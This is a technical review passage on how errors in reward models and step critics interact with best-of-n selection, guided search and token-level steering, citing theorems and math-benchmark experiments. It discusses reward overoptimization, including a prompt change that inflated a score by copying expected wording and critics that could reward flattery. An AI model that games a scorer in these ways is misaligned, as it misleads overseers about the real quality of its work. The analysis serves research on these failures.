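The main earlier result comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their Theorem 5 considers only responses whose score exceeds a threshold t. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

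E[quality | score ≥ t] → E[quality] as t → ∞

so even the strictest selection does no better than none. Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, in which the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper bound. There, expected quality grows without limit. A threshold isn't quite the same as picking the best of n, but both select from the upper end of the scores.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. For 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores, but the highest scores they found were too low to cause the failure. They conclude that the scores are consistent with light-tailed error.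 The evidence covers only two fairly small models, and sampling provides little evidence about the rarest outputs.

A heavy tail in the scores does not by itself show that the highest-scoring responses are errors. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the tail of the score distribution to judge how cautious selection should be, which is practical because nobody has to label the responses. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) points out that the extreme scores may belong mostly to correct answers, in which case sampling more candidates helps.

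Best-of-n has some built-in protection because it can make a response at most n times as likely as under the base model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that its expected score grows no faster than roughly (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is smaller for heavier tails. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit on individual responses. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a trained model could in principle get an arbitrarily high average score at almost zero KL divergence, with no gain in quality.

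### Errors that depend on quality

Earlier experiments found that heavy optimization lowered quality, which is surprising if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, while all others are scored perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Expected quality is about 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3. At much higher thresholds it rises again but levels off at 1, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow without limit. The limit is 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because mediocre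 responses with quality near 1 need the least error to reach a very high score and so come to dominate.

Best-of-n can choose a response that is worse than average. Gui and colleagues proved that if a score's errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on response quality, then as n grows, the quality of the chosen response approaches the level at which the spread is largest. If scores are noisiest for the worst responses, best-of-n ends up choosing the worst. In one simulation where quality declined this way, the score still ranked responses with an accuracy of 0.828, so high accuracy on pairwise comparisons doesn't rule out the problem.

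Yano and colleagues describe the same effect as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The incorrect side catches up at about

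n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8, n* is about 260. Lowering the second standard deviation to 0.7 raises n* to about 270,000. This sensitivity makes the turning point hard to predict from estimated means and standard deviations. The formula also leaves out how common correct answers are, and it gives the point where the two maxima meet, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

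When selection goes from one candidate to two, the change in accuracy depends on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one in a direct comparison. When the number of candidates is large, accuracy depends on which answers get the most extreme scores. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of pairs and still fail under extensive search.

Yano and colleagues tested this with real reward models, scoring 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew. Gui and colleagues, using public data with 32 responses per prompt, found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The two findings are compatible, since a pool of 32 contains few responses from the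 extreme top of the score range. Finding no decline at n = 32 therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe at n = 10,000.

A separate test by Gui and colleagues directly shows the link with the calibration curve. They had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. When the models were given both the question and the answer, no curve clearly declined. When they were given only the answer, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct less often than average.

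Errors in the score can also depend on a feature of the text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which a change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the model to copy the expected wording, but the model's precision at finding defects did not improve. More samples don't average out such an error, because every response with the favoured wording gets the same undeserved bonus.

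### How much loss an average error allows

Another approach asks what one can guarantee from the size of the error alone, with no assumption about its distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the error by its mean square over the base model's responses, ε². They compare best-of-n with some better way of answering the same prompt. Up to constant factors, and once n is large enough, the loss in true reward is at most

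R · C · ln(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

R is the maximum reward. C, the coverage, measures how much more likely the better method's responses are under that method than under the base model. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises with n because selection can make an inaccurately scored response up to n times as likely.

Suppose that R · C · ln(R/ε) is 5 and ε is 0.01. Ignoring the constants, the bound is 0.53 at n = 10, 0.15 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 1,000. The bound is lowest at n = 100, but finding this value requires knowing both the error and the coverage for the prompt, which an operator normally doesn't know.

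A small average error can still lead to a large loss if the error is concentrated in a few responses. For example, a reward model might score everything correctly except for one response in a thousand, which is worth 0 but gets the top score of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.001, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate selects that response 0.1% of the time with one candidate, 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand.

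Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which the loss grows as √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so removing the second term requires further assumptions about the errors. But this is a worst case, and if the errors are independent and normally distributed, quality keeps improving even though the bound gets worse. In their experiments on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. The theory shows that such a decline is possible for a given average error, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular reward model will cause one.

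### A bad prefix that outranks every good one

The results so far concern finished responses. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a single choice among prefixes during a search. A prefix is viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Theorem 1 of the paper gives a minimum probability that greedy search picks a non-viable prefix when viable ones are available.

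The critic's score is the true value plus a bias plus noise. The bias can differ between prefixes but stays within a fixed limit. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent across candidates. Let N₊ be the number of viable candidates, N₋ the number of non-viable ones, and Γ the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one in true value plus bias. For any cutoff λ,

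P(greedy picks a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^N₊ × [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N₋ ]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable prefix stays below λ. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable prefix has noise above Γ + λ. If both happen, that non-viable prefix beats all the viable ones, because its noise more than makes up the largest possible deficit. Since the noise terms are independent, the probabilities multiply.

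In the opening example, with one viable candidate, fifteen non-viable ones, σ = 0.5 and Γ = 1, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 20% on the probability of choosing a non-viable candidate. The actual probability is 40%, so the bound is valid but loose. The bound rises with the number of non-viable candidates and falls with the number of viable ones. A weak base model produces more of the former and fewer of the latter, which limits how far a critic can compensate for it. The result doesn't show that a wider search does worse, since the bound drops to about 3% with ten viable candidates and 150 non-viable ones.

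For beam search, the corresponding bound requires enough non-viable prefixes above the cutoff to fill the beam. A wider beam therefore lowers the minimum risk of losing every viable prefix but does not eliminate it.

The assumptions are only partly realistic. Joo and Klabjan chose normal noise for mathematical convenience and say it isn't meant to describe all of a critic's errors. A trained critic gives the same prefix the same score every time, so "noise" here means unpredictable differences between prefixes. Candidates at one step usually share most of their text, so they probably share much of their error too, and shared error doesn't affect the ranking. If half of the error variance in the example were common to all sixteen candidates, a bad one would win about 17% of the time instead of 40%.

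Errors shared only by the bad candidates have the opposite effect. If all fifteen contain the same persuasive mistake and the critic overrates each by 0.5, in addition to the independent noise, a bad candidate wins about 74% of the time. The theorem allows for this because Γ includes the bias, but the limit on bias is informative only if it is small. Joo and Klabjan suggest that a sufficiently strong PRM can meet that limit. Park and colleagues measured a gap of 0.51 between predicted and observed success on AIME problems, which suggests that a PRM may not meet it on unfamiliar material.

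Taken literally, the definition of viability also makes nearly every prefix viable, because almost any flawed prefix has some continuation that corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The theorem is more useful if "non-viable" means that the base model is very unlikely to recover. Finally, Joo and Klabjan assume that bias and noise never increase as the solution gets longer, since the outcome becomes easier to judge near the end. That is plausible for ordinary solutions, but a search that has already favoured overrated steps may produce text that the critic judges less accurately.

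## How small errors add up over a long response

Steering a response token by token can require thousands of scores from the critic, so an error rate that hardly matters for a single choice can determine how the whole response turns out. How fast the damage grows depends on whether the procedure can return to text it has rejected, and on how the critic's errors at one prefix relate to its errors at the next.

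### Losing the last good branch

With one good candidate, one bad rival and a critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bad candidate wins 7.9% of the time. Suppose a greedy search faces this choice at each of ten steps, the errors are independent, and no later step can repair a bad one. The chance that the search still has a good prefix at the end is

(1 − 0.079)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

After 30 steps it is about 8%, although the critic still makes the right choice 92% of the time.

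Relaxing the assumptions makes a search more likely to end on a good prefix. If half of the problems carry no risk and the other half carry a 15.8% risk per step, the average risk is the same, but 59% of ten-step searches keep a good prefix. If instead the base model repairs a bad prefix with probability 0.1 at each later step, 62% end on a good one.

The calculation also leaves out how the base model would do alone. *Guided Verifier* (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue that step-by-step checks help more as solutions get longer. If the base model makes a fatal error at a fraction ε of steps, and the verifier misses a fraction δ of those errors, the chance of success over T steps rises from (1 − ε)^T to (1 − εδ)^T. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, that is 74% instead of 35% after ten steps, and 40% instead of 4% after thirty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026)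 reaches a similar conclusion for an ideal checker that never makes a prefix worse. A critic can therefore make more mistakes in total on longer solutions and still be worth having, if the base model alone would have made even more. However, the formula doesn't account for real critics also rejecting good steps.

### Less noise at each step, more risk overall

Joo and Klabjan extend their bound for a single choice to a whole greedy search. In their analysis, a step fails if the base model generates no viable candidate or the critic ranks a non-viable one first. If each candidate is viable with probability p, all N candidates are non-viable with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.25 and N = 4, this probability is 32%, so a search with a perfect critic would complete ten steps only 2% of the time. With N = 16, the probability falls to 1%, and the same search would succeed 90% of the time. But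 the larger sample also contains about twelve non-viable candidates per step, which gives an imperfect critic more chances to overrate one.

Let δₜ be the minimum probability of failure at step t, given that the search has survived until then. The result for the whole search is

P(still viable after T steps) ≤ E[ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T) ]

The average is over possible search histories, so the problems don't all have to be equally hard. If δₜ never drops below some fixed positive number, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows.

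The risk that grows with depth is the total over all choices so far, so it is consistent with Joo and Klabjan's assumption that the critic's noise and bias at any single choice never increase as the solution gets longer. In the table, each choice is again between one good and one bad candidate, and the standard deviation of the critic's errors falls by 0.05 per step.

| Step | Standard deviation of error | Risk at this step | Risk so far |
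|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.9% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | 19.3% |

The total risk can't fall as the search continues, because a greedy search never recovers a prefix it has dropped. The total can level off, though, and here almost all the risk comes from the first four steps. Whether a long search is nearly certain to fail therefore depends on how quickly the critic improves with depth, which the theorem doesn't determine.

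The paper's theorems don't show the stronger claim in its abstract, that non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive spuriously high scores as depth increases. Under the noise assumption, later choices are safer if the number of candidates and the lead of the viable ones stay the same. The risk per step could still rise for other reasons, such as the base model generating fewer viable steps late in a solution.

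The experiments don't settle whether noise shrinks with depth. Joo and Klabjan estimated the size of the critic's error at different depths for several problems and found no clear pattern. When they had no true step scores, they used the variation in the critic's own scores within a solution, which is only a rough guide to how wrong those scores are.

### A ten per cent bias at every token

When a procedure samples from reweighted probabilities instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate, a small error only shifts the odds. Example 3.1 in Rohatgi and colleagues' paper shows that these shifts also accumulate. The base model writes a string of H tokens, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A string scores 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. After h tokens without a c, the true value is the chance of avoiding c for the rest of the string, (2/3)^(H−h). The critic's estimates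 are correct for every prefix except those ending in a, where they are too high by a fraction ε.

With exact values, the multiplication rule would choose a and b with probability 1/2 each and never choose c. With this critic and ε = 0.1, the weights are 1.1, 1 and 0, so the probability of a is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. The same bias applies at every token.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Here the two distributions differ only in the number of a's. In 400 tokens, the ideal sampler writes 200 a's on average and the biased one about 209.5, both with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of at least 205 a's is about 33% under the ideal sampler and 69% under the biased one, and the difference between these probabilities is the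 total variation distance at that length.

| Tokens | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The distance grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches 1, because the average surplus of a's grows in proportion to H while random variation grows only as √H. To keep the distortion at 10,000 tokens as small as it is at 100, the critic's error would have to drop from 10% to about 1%.

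The constraint still holds despite these errors, because the critic gives every prefix containing c a value of 0. Every finished string therefore scores 1, as it would with perfect values. An operator who measured only the share of responses that pass the check would see nothing wrong. But the errors change which of the permitted responses the model writes. At 10,000 tokens, about half of the strings the ideal sampler would produce have at most 5,000 a's, and each of these is at least 85,000 times less likely under the flawed critic. Drawing a few more samples would not recover them. If a stood for a hedging phrase and b for a direct answer, nearly all long replies would hedge too much, even though each choice between the two was almost fair.

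Errors add up in the same way when they favour different tokens at different prefixes. If a coin toss decided at each prefix whether a or b got the extra 10%, the total variation distance would be the same, because one could count the favoured tokens instead of the a's. The distortion would be harder to notice, since a's and b's would be equally common on average.

Using the critic less often slows the accumulation of errors. If the sampler draws blocks of 20 tokens and accepts or rejects each block according to its value, the bias affects only the last token of each block, and the distance at 10,000 tokens drops from 0.98 to about 0.41. This takes more computation, because only one block in about 3,300 avoids c.

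Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the test with a trained value network instead of a constructed error. They compared token-by-token sampling with VGB, their backtracking method. VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer.

### A value estimate that comes one token late

In Example 3.2, the accumulated error does reduce the score. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the score is the share of 1s. The goal is the ideal distribution for training with a KL penalty of β = 1/H, which chooses 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, at every position. The critic returns the correct value for the prefix without its newest token.

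The estimate fully accounts for every token except the latest one, so "prefix + 0" and "prefix + 1" get the same score when the sampler compares them, and the steered model writes exactly what the base model would have written. The average score is 0.50 instead of 0.73, even though the estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1.9. The estimate includes each token one step later, but by then all the remaining candidates share that token, so the information can't affect the choice between them.

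Delays of this kind are plausible in practice, since a mistaken step may become recognizable only when the next line goes wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task to produce such delays. At many positions, the true value depended on whether a count was odd or even, which is very hard for neural networks to learn, while other positions revealed the answer. VGB needed less computing time than token-by-token sampling to find a correct response, and its advantage grew with response length.

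Larger blocks also reduce the harm from a delay. If the sampler chose among blocks of 20 tokens, a delay of one token would leave only the last token of each block without guidance, and the average score would be 0.72. If the critic's estimates lagged by a whole reasoning step, the blocks would need to be longer than a step.

### When errors don't grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that one class of critics avoids the accumulation. Suppose a critic's estimates share the averaging property of true values at every prefix:

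V̂(prefix) = Σ π₀(token | prefix) · V̂(prefix + token)

The critic is then the exact value function of some objective, though perhaps not the intended one. Its intermediate estimates therefore cancel over a whole response under the multiplication rule, so only its estimates for finished responses affect the output.

If every estimate is within a factor of κ of the true value, the general bound on the total variation distance is H·√(2 ln κ), where H is the response length in tokens. For a consistent critic, the bound is √(2 ln κ). At κ = 1.1, the bound for a consistent critic is 0.44 at any length, while the general bound exceeds 1 at three tokens and becomes uninformative, since total variation distance is never more than 1.

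The critic in Example 3.1 isn't consistent. If v is the true value of a permitted prefix one token further on, the critic's estimates for a, b and c average (1.1v + v + 0)/3 = 0.70v, but its estimate for the present prefix is either 0.67v or 0.73v. A consistent critic could not give a small bonus to a at every token and still stay within 10% of the truth. Consistency would make the bonuses multiply along the string, so the estimate for a string made entirely of a's would be far too high and would violate the bound on κ. A critic that satisfies both consistency and the error limit may therefore be harder to train than one that satisfies only the error limit.

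One can get consistency by construction. Train a second language model π̃ and define the value of a prefix through the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's:

V̂(prefix + token) = V̂(prefix) · π̃(token | prefix) / π₀(token | prefix)

Because π̃'s probabilities sum to 1, the averaging property holds automatically, and steering with V̂ amounts to sampling from π̃. Rohatgi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such implicit value functions guided individual tokens better than explicit ones, and suggest that the theorem explains why. Training a critic by regression on rollouts does not ensure that it is consistent.

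Developers could test a critic for consistency without labels by comparing its estimate for a prefix with the weighted average of its estimates for the next tokens. Passing would not show that the critic is right, since a critic that consistently valued flattery would also pass, and steering with it would produce flattering replies. Backtracking is the other remedy, and with exact final scores it removes the distortion even when the critic is inconsistent. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) reports the same for continuous outputs, where errors in the critic slow the sampler but don't change its target.

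### Deeper search and worse play

Looking further ahead to compensate for unreliable scores can lead to worse choices. Beal, Nau and Pearl showed around 1980 that this happens in some games when programs use minimax search, an effect known as lookahead pathology. A minimax program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. It then works back to the current position, taking the maximum score at its own moves and the minimum at its opponent's.

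*Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) attributes the pathology to minimax amplifying the evaluation function's errors. Suppose that every position offers two moves, and that a winning player has exactly one move that keeps the win, while a losing player has none that wins. The evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time, independently at each position. If the program looks one move ahead, a lost position looks won when either of the two positions after it is mislabeled, which happens 19% of the time. The program misjudges the present position 10% of the time if it evaluates it directly, about 17% if it looks two moves ahead, about 27% with four moves, and over a third with six.

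Each available move is another chance for an error, so with 30 moves instead of two, a lost position would look won 96% of the time after one step back. Independence matters too, because taking the maximum would add little error if all the moves from a position led to similar positions and the evaluation function misjudged them together. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that a unified analysis by Nau and others found the pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, the values of nearby positions have low similarity, and the evaluation function has few distinct values.

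The original demonstrations used an artificial game called board splitting. Two players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed 0s and 1s and keeping only one piece, until a single square decides the winner. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), written in the 1980s, describes how counting the 1s evaluates a board fairly accurately, and more accurately when the board is smaller. Deeper search still led to worse decisions on large enough boards. According to Pearl's analysis, accuracy has to improve by more than 50% with each further level of search to make up for the errors that minimax adds.

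Many real games have early endings that provide this improvement. When a search reaches checkmate, its result for that position is exact, and deeper searches find more such positions. Abramson tested this explanation by adding a rule that detected some forced wins before the end of the board-splitting game. He ran 100 random games for each setting. In every setting where simple counting got worse with depth, the version with the new rule did not.

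Chess programs therefore have two protections. Neighbouring positions usually resemble each other, and deeper search reaches checkmates and other positions that are easier to evaluate. Deeper minimax search was a main reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The protection isn't complete. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports cases where searching deeper led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle.

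Monte Carlo tree search averages results instead of taking maxima and minima, but more search can still make its choices worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied its most common form on artificial games in which one move from each winning position is guaranteed to keep the win. They could set the critical rate, which is the probability that any other move throws the win away. They proved that when every other move loses, a search that explores very widely gets worse with more computation, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Most positions in a wide search tree are at its deepest level, where the share of wins becomes almost the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the average is little help in choosing between them. With two moves per position, the difference between these shares halves at each level and is about 0.001 after ten levels.

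The theorem requires an unrealistically strong preference for exploration, but the problem also appeared at ordinary settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 search iterations. With a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions in every combination. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves and wide exploration, and at 0.5 it hardly ever happened.

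### Whether text resembles chess

Text generation has no opponent, so a search takes maxima but never minima. Errors therefore inflate the scores of all branches, and they distort the ranking most when the critic inflates some branches more than others. The pathology can still occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* reports that it is a practical problem in pathfinding, where a single agent looks for a route.

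In text, as in chess, competing continuations are nearly identical, so a critic's errors on them are probably similar and partly cancel when it compares them. The true values can still be far apart. Changing one sign in an equation makes a correct solution wrong, and a critic that gives both versions similar scores fails to distinguish them. A single chess move can matter as much. In 40–50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, a chess engine judged that over 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the likely winner. But the damage from a bad chess move often shows within a few moves, when a piece is lost or the king is in danger.

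Ordinary prose offers no such correction midway. In text generation, the closest equivalent to checkmate is a test with a definite answer, such as running a program, checking a step of a formal proof or searching for a forbidden letter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* similarly argues that checking prefixes helps with code and structured data but not with creative writing, whose quality depends on the whole text. For an open-ended reply, even the final score usually comes from a learned model, so a deeper search may only replace one estimate with another. The comparison with chess is therefore most reassuring for tasks where the search can run definite tests along the way, and weakest for judgements such as whether a long conversation is safe.

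## What happens when search is scaled up on reasoning tasks

Searching with a critic usually helps when it uses little compute. As compute increases, the benefit often shrinks, and in some experiments search does worse than plain sampling. When this happens depends on the critic, how familiar the problems are, and what the researchers measure.

Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can grade thousands of final answers against an answer key without relying on the critic. There is no answer key for harmful text, so another learned model usually judges it. That model may share the critic's mistakes, in which case the experiment would miss the errors that search exploits. Individual failures can also matter more for safety than for mathematics. A search that raises accuracy from 70% to 75% is an improvement even if it gets a few problems wrong that the base model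 used to solve, but a few seriously harmful replies could outweigh many small gains in safety. Results from mathematics therefore show how search behaves with an imperfect critic, but we can't use them to estimate how often steering for safety would fail.

### Repeated sampling overtakes beam search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the base model writes complete solutions independently, without guidance from a critic. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. One critic was a value model, and the other was a PRM trained on step labels.

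Yu and colleagues compared a search that kept 32 prefixes, and so returned 32 finished solutions, with 32 independent samples. The search sampled eight possible next steps for each prefix it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution, which should have given it an advantage. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct.

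With a single solution, search did much better than sampling. On GSM8K, beam search with the PRM beat a single sample by over 20 percentage points for both models. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at only four solutions. At 32, search trailed by about 20 points with the value model and by nearly 30 with the PRM.

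The table shows how much search changed coverage for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
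| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty for the value model, but is largest at level 4 for the PRM. Part of the increase with difficulty may be a ceiling effect, since 32 attempts at an easy problem nearly always include a correct one, leaving little room for a gap. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left one level out of the training data of both the base model and the critic. The loss at 32 solutions was then larger in every case, though by only 1.3 points for the PRM on level 5.

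To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the value model was used to keep 8 of 64 prefixes at each step. They sampled 4 continuations of each prefix on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called the prefix valid if any of them reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the candidates at some step included a valid prefix, but the search kept no valid ones. In the rest, the base model had not generated a valid prefix.

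These percentages probably overstate how badly the critic performed. A prefix with a true value of only about 0.06 can count as valid, and even a good critic could easily rank it below a hopeless one. Selection failures were most common where few candidates were valid. But a separate test of the first step, with up to 256 candidates, suggests that the critic was also partly at fault. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the critic's success at keeping one barely improved, levelled off or fell.

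### Finding a correct answer and returning one

Varied samples improve coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, the coverage of 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If search raises each solution's chance of being correct to 30%, but all 32 solutions share their early steps and so succeed or fail together, coverage is only 30%, even though each solution is six times as likely to be correct.

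Repeated sampling is the better choice here if something can reliably identify the correct solution, as a proof checker or a program's tests can. A user who receives one answer may be better off with search. Yu and colleagues say their work concerns coverage rather than the accuracy of a single chosen answer, so the losses at 32 solutions don't show that search made the final answers worse. With one solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, so the early gains are gains in accuracy.

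Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, measured the loss of variety directly. They generated five solutions to each of 100 problems from MATH and 100 from the harder OlympiadBench, and scored how much the solutions differed in wording, with 0 meaning identical. Independent samples scored 0.49 on MATH and 0.55 on OlympiadBench, while beam search with a PRM scored 0.15 and 0.18. Coverage was only slightly lower with beam search, at 78% against 80% on MATH and 43% against 46% on OlympiadBench, but the large losses in Yu and colleagues' experiments came with more than five solutions.

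### Twenty-three problem sets and one critic

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of a single final answer. It tested one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the PRM from the same family on 23 sets of mathematics problems. In the table, majority vote means taking the most common final answer, without a critic.

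| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

In a paired test across the problem sets, neither beam search nor tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated considerably more text. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates per step than with 6, scoring 71.2%.

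Greedy best-first search did far worse than the others. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the whole tree, so it needs scores that are comparable between short and long prefixes. It also stops at the first finished solution instead of choosing among several. A version that favoured longer prefixes reached only 48.1%.

For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight independent solutions was correct. Best-of-8 reached 72.7% accuracy, so for about 7% of problems the base model found a correct solution but the PRM scored a wrong one higher. A better PRM could have raised accuracy without changing the base model.

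Cinquin and colleagues also checked how well the scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They take this as evidence that the PRM becomes less reliable for early steps. But the correlation would probably fall even with a perfect critic, because less of the outcome is settled early on. For a critic that returned the exact true value V,

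correlation(V, outcome) = standard deviation of V / standard deviation of the outcome

Suppose half of all solutions succeed, and a prefix's value is its true probability of success. If early prefixes have values of 0.4 or 0.6, equally often, the correlation between value and outcome is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If late prefixes have values of 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The lower correlation measured for early prefixes could therefore result from the critic's errors, real uncertainty about how the solution will end, or both. In any of these cases, the critic's estimates are least informative when the search makes its first choices.

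The correlations were also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training covered, than on the other sets. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, who found much larger calibration errors on unfamiliar competition problems. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same faults to give similar results. However, they tested only one PRM with one base model, and they used only eight samples for best-of-n.

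### Easy questions, rare answers and varied samples

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied when selection by a reward model goes wrong. They used two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, and two reward models, one that scores whole responses and one that scores individual steps. They sorted problems from MATH-500 into five difficulty levels by how many of ten sampled answers were correct, then drew 32 answers per problem.

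Best-of-n was less accurate than a majority vote on the easiest problems and more accurate on the hardest. Tree search showed a similar pattern. If the base model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, about 26 of 32 answers will be right, and a majority vote is almost certain to succeed. Best-of-32 fails if the reward model gives any of the six wrong answers the highest score. On a hard question with three right answers out of 32, the vote will probably fail if several wrong answers agree, but the reward model can still pick one of the three.

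On easy questions, best-of-n therefore did worse than voting, but not necessarily worse than a single sample. Li and colleagues' definition of difficulty also favours voting on these questions, since a question counts as easy when most of the samples are right.

As the number of samples rose, the selected answer changed from right to wrong more often, and this happened more with reward models than with voting. This count excludes changes from wrong to right, which must have roughly offset the changes from right to wrong, because overall accuracy levelled off after a small number of samples.

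For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn from a limited range of responses and misjudge unusual ones. That may be right, but chance could produce some of the pattern. If most wrong answers are scattered over many different values, ranking them at random would also tend to put a rare one on top.

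Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, steadily lowered the accuracy of best-of-n. But majority voting and coverage stayed stable until the temperature passed about 0.9. Tree search worked best with about five branches at each point and a depth of three to five steps.

This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that search lost because its solutions were too similar, since the two studies measure different things. Variety makes the sample more likely to contain a correct answer, which raises coverage, but it also brings in more unusual wrong answers that the scorer may overrate. An operator with a reliable checker should therefore want more variety than one who relies on a learned critic.

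### Where search does better

In Li and colleagues' own comparison of methods, beam search clearly beat best-of-n in some cases. With Qwen2.5-3B and a PRM, beam search solved 73% of the MATH problems and best-of-n solved 61%. On GSM8K, they solved 95% and 87%. With Llama 3.1-8B, beam search did worse than best-of-n, solving 56% against 62% on MATH and 15% against 23% on OlympiadBench, so a result for one base model may not hold for another, even on the same problems.

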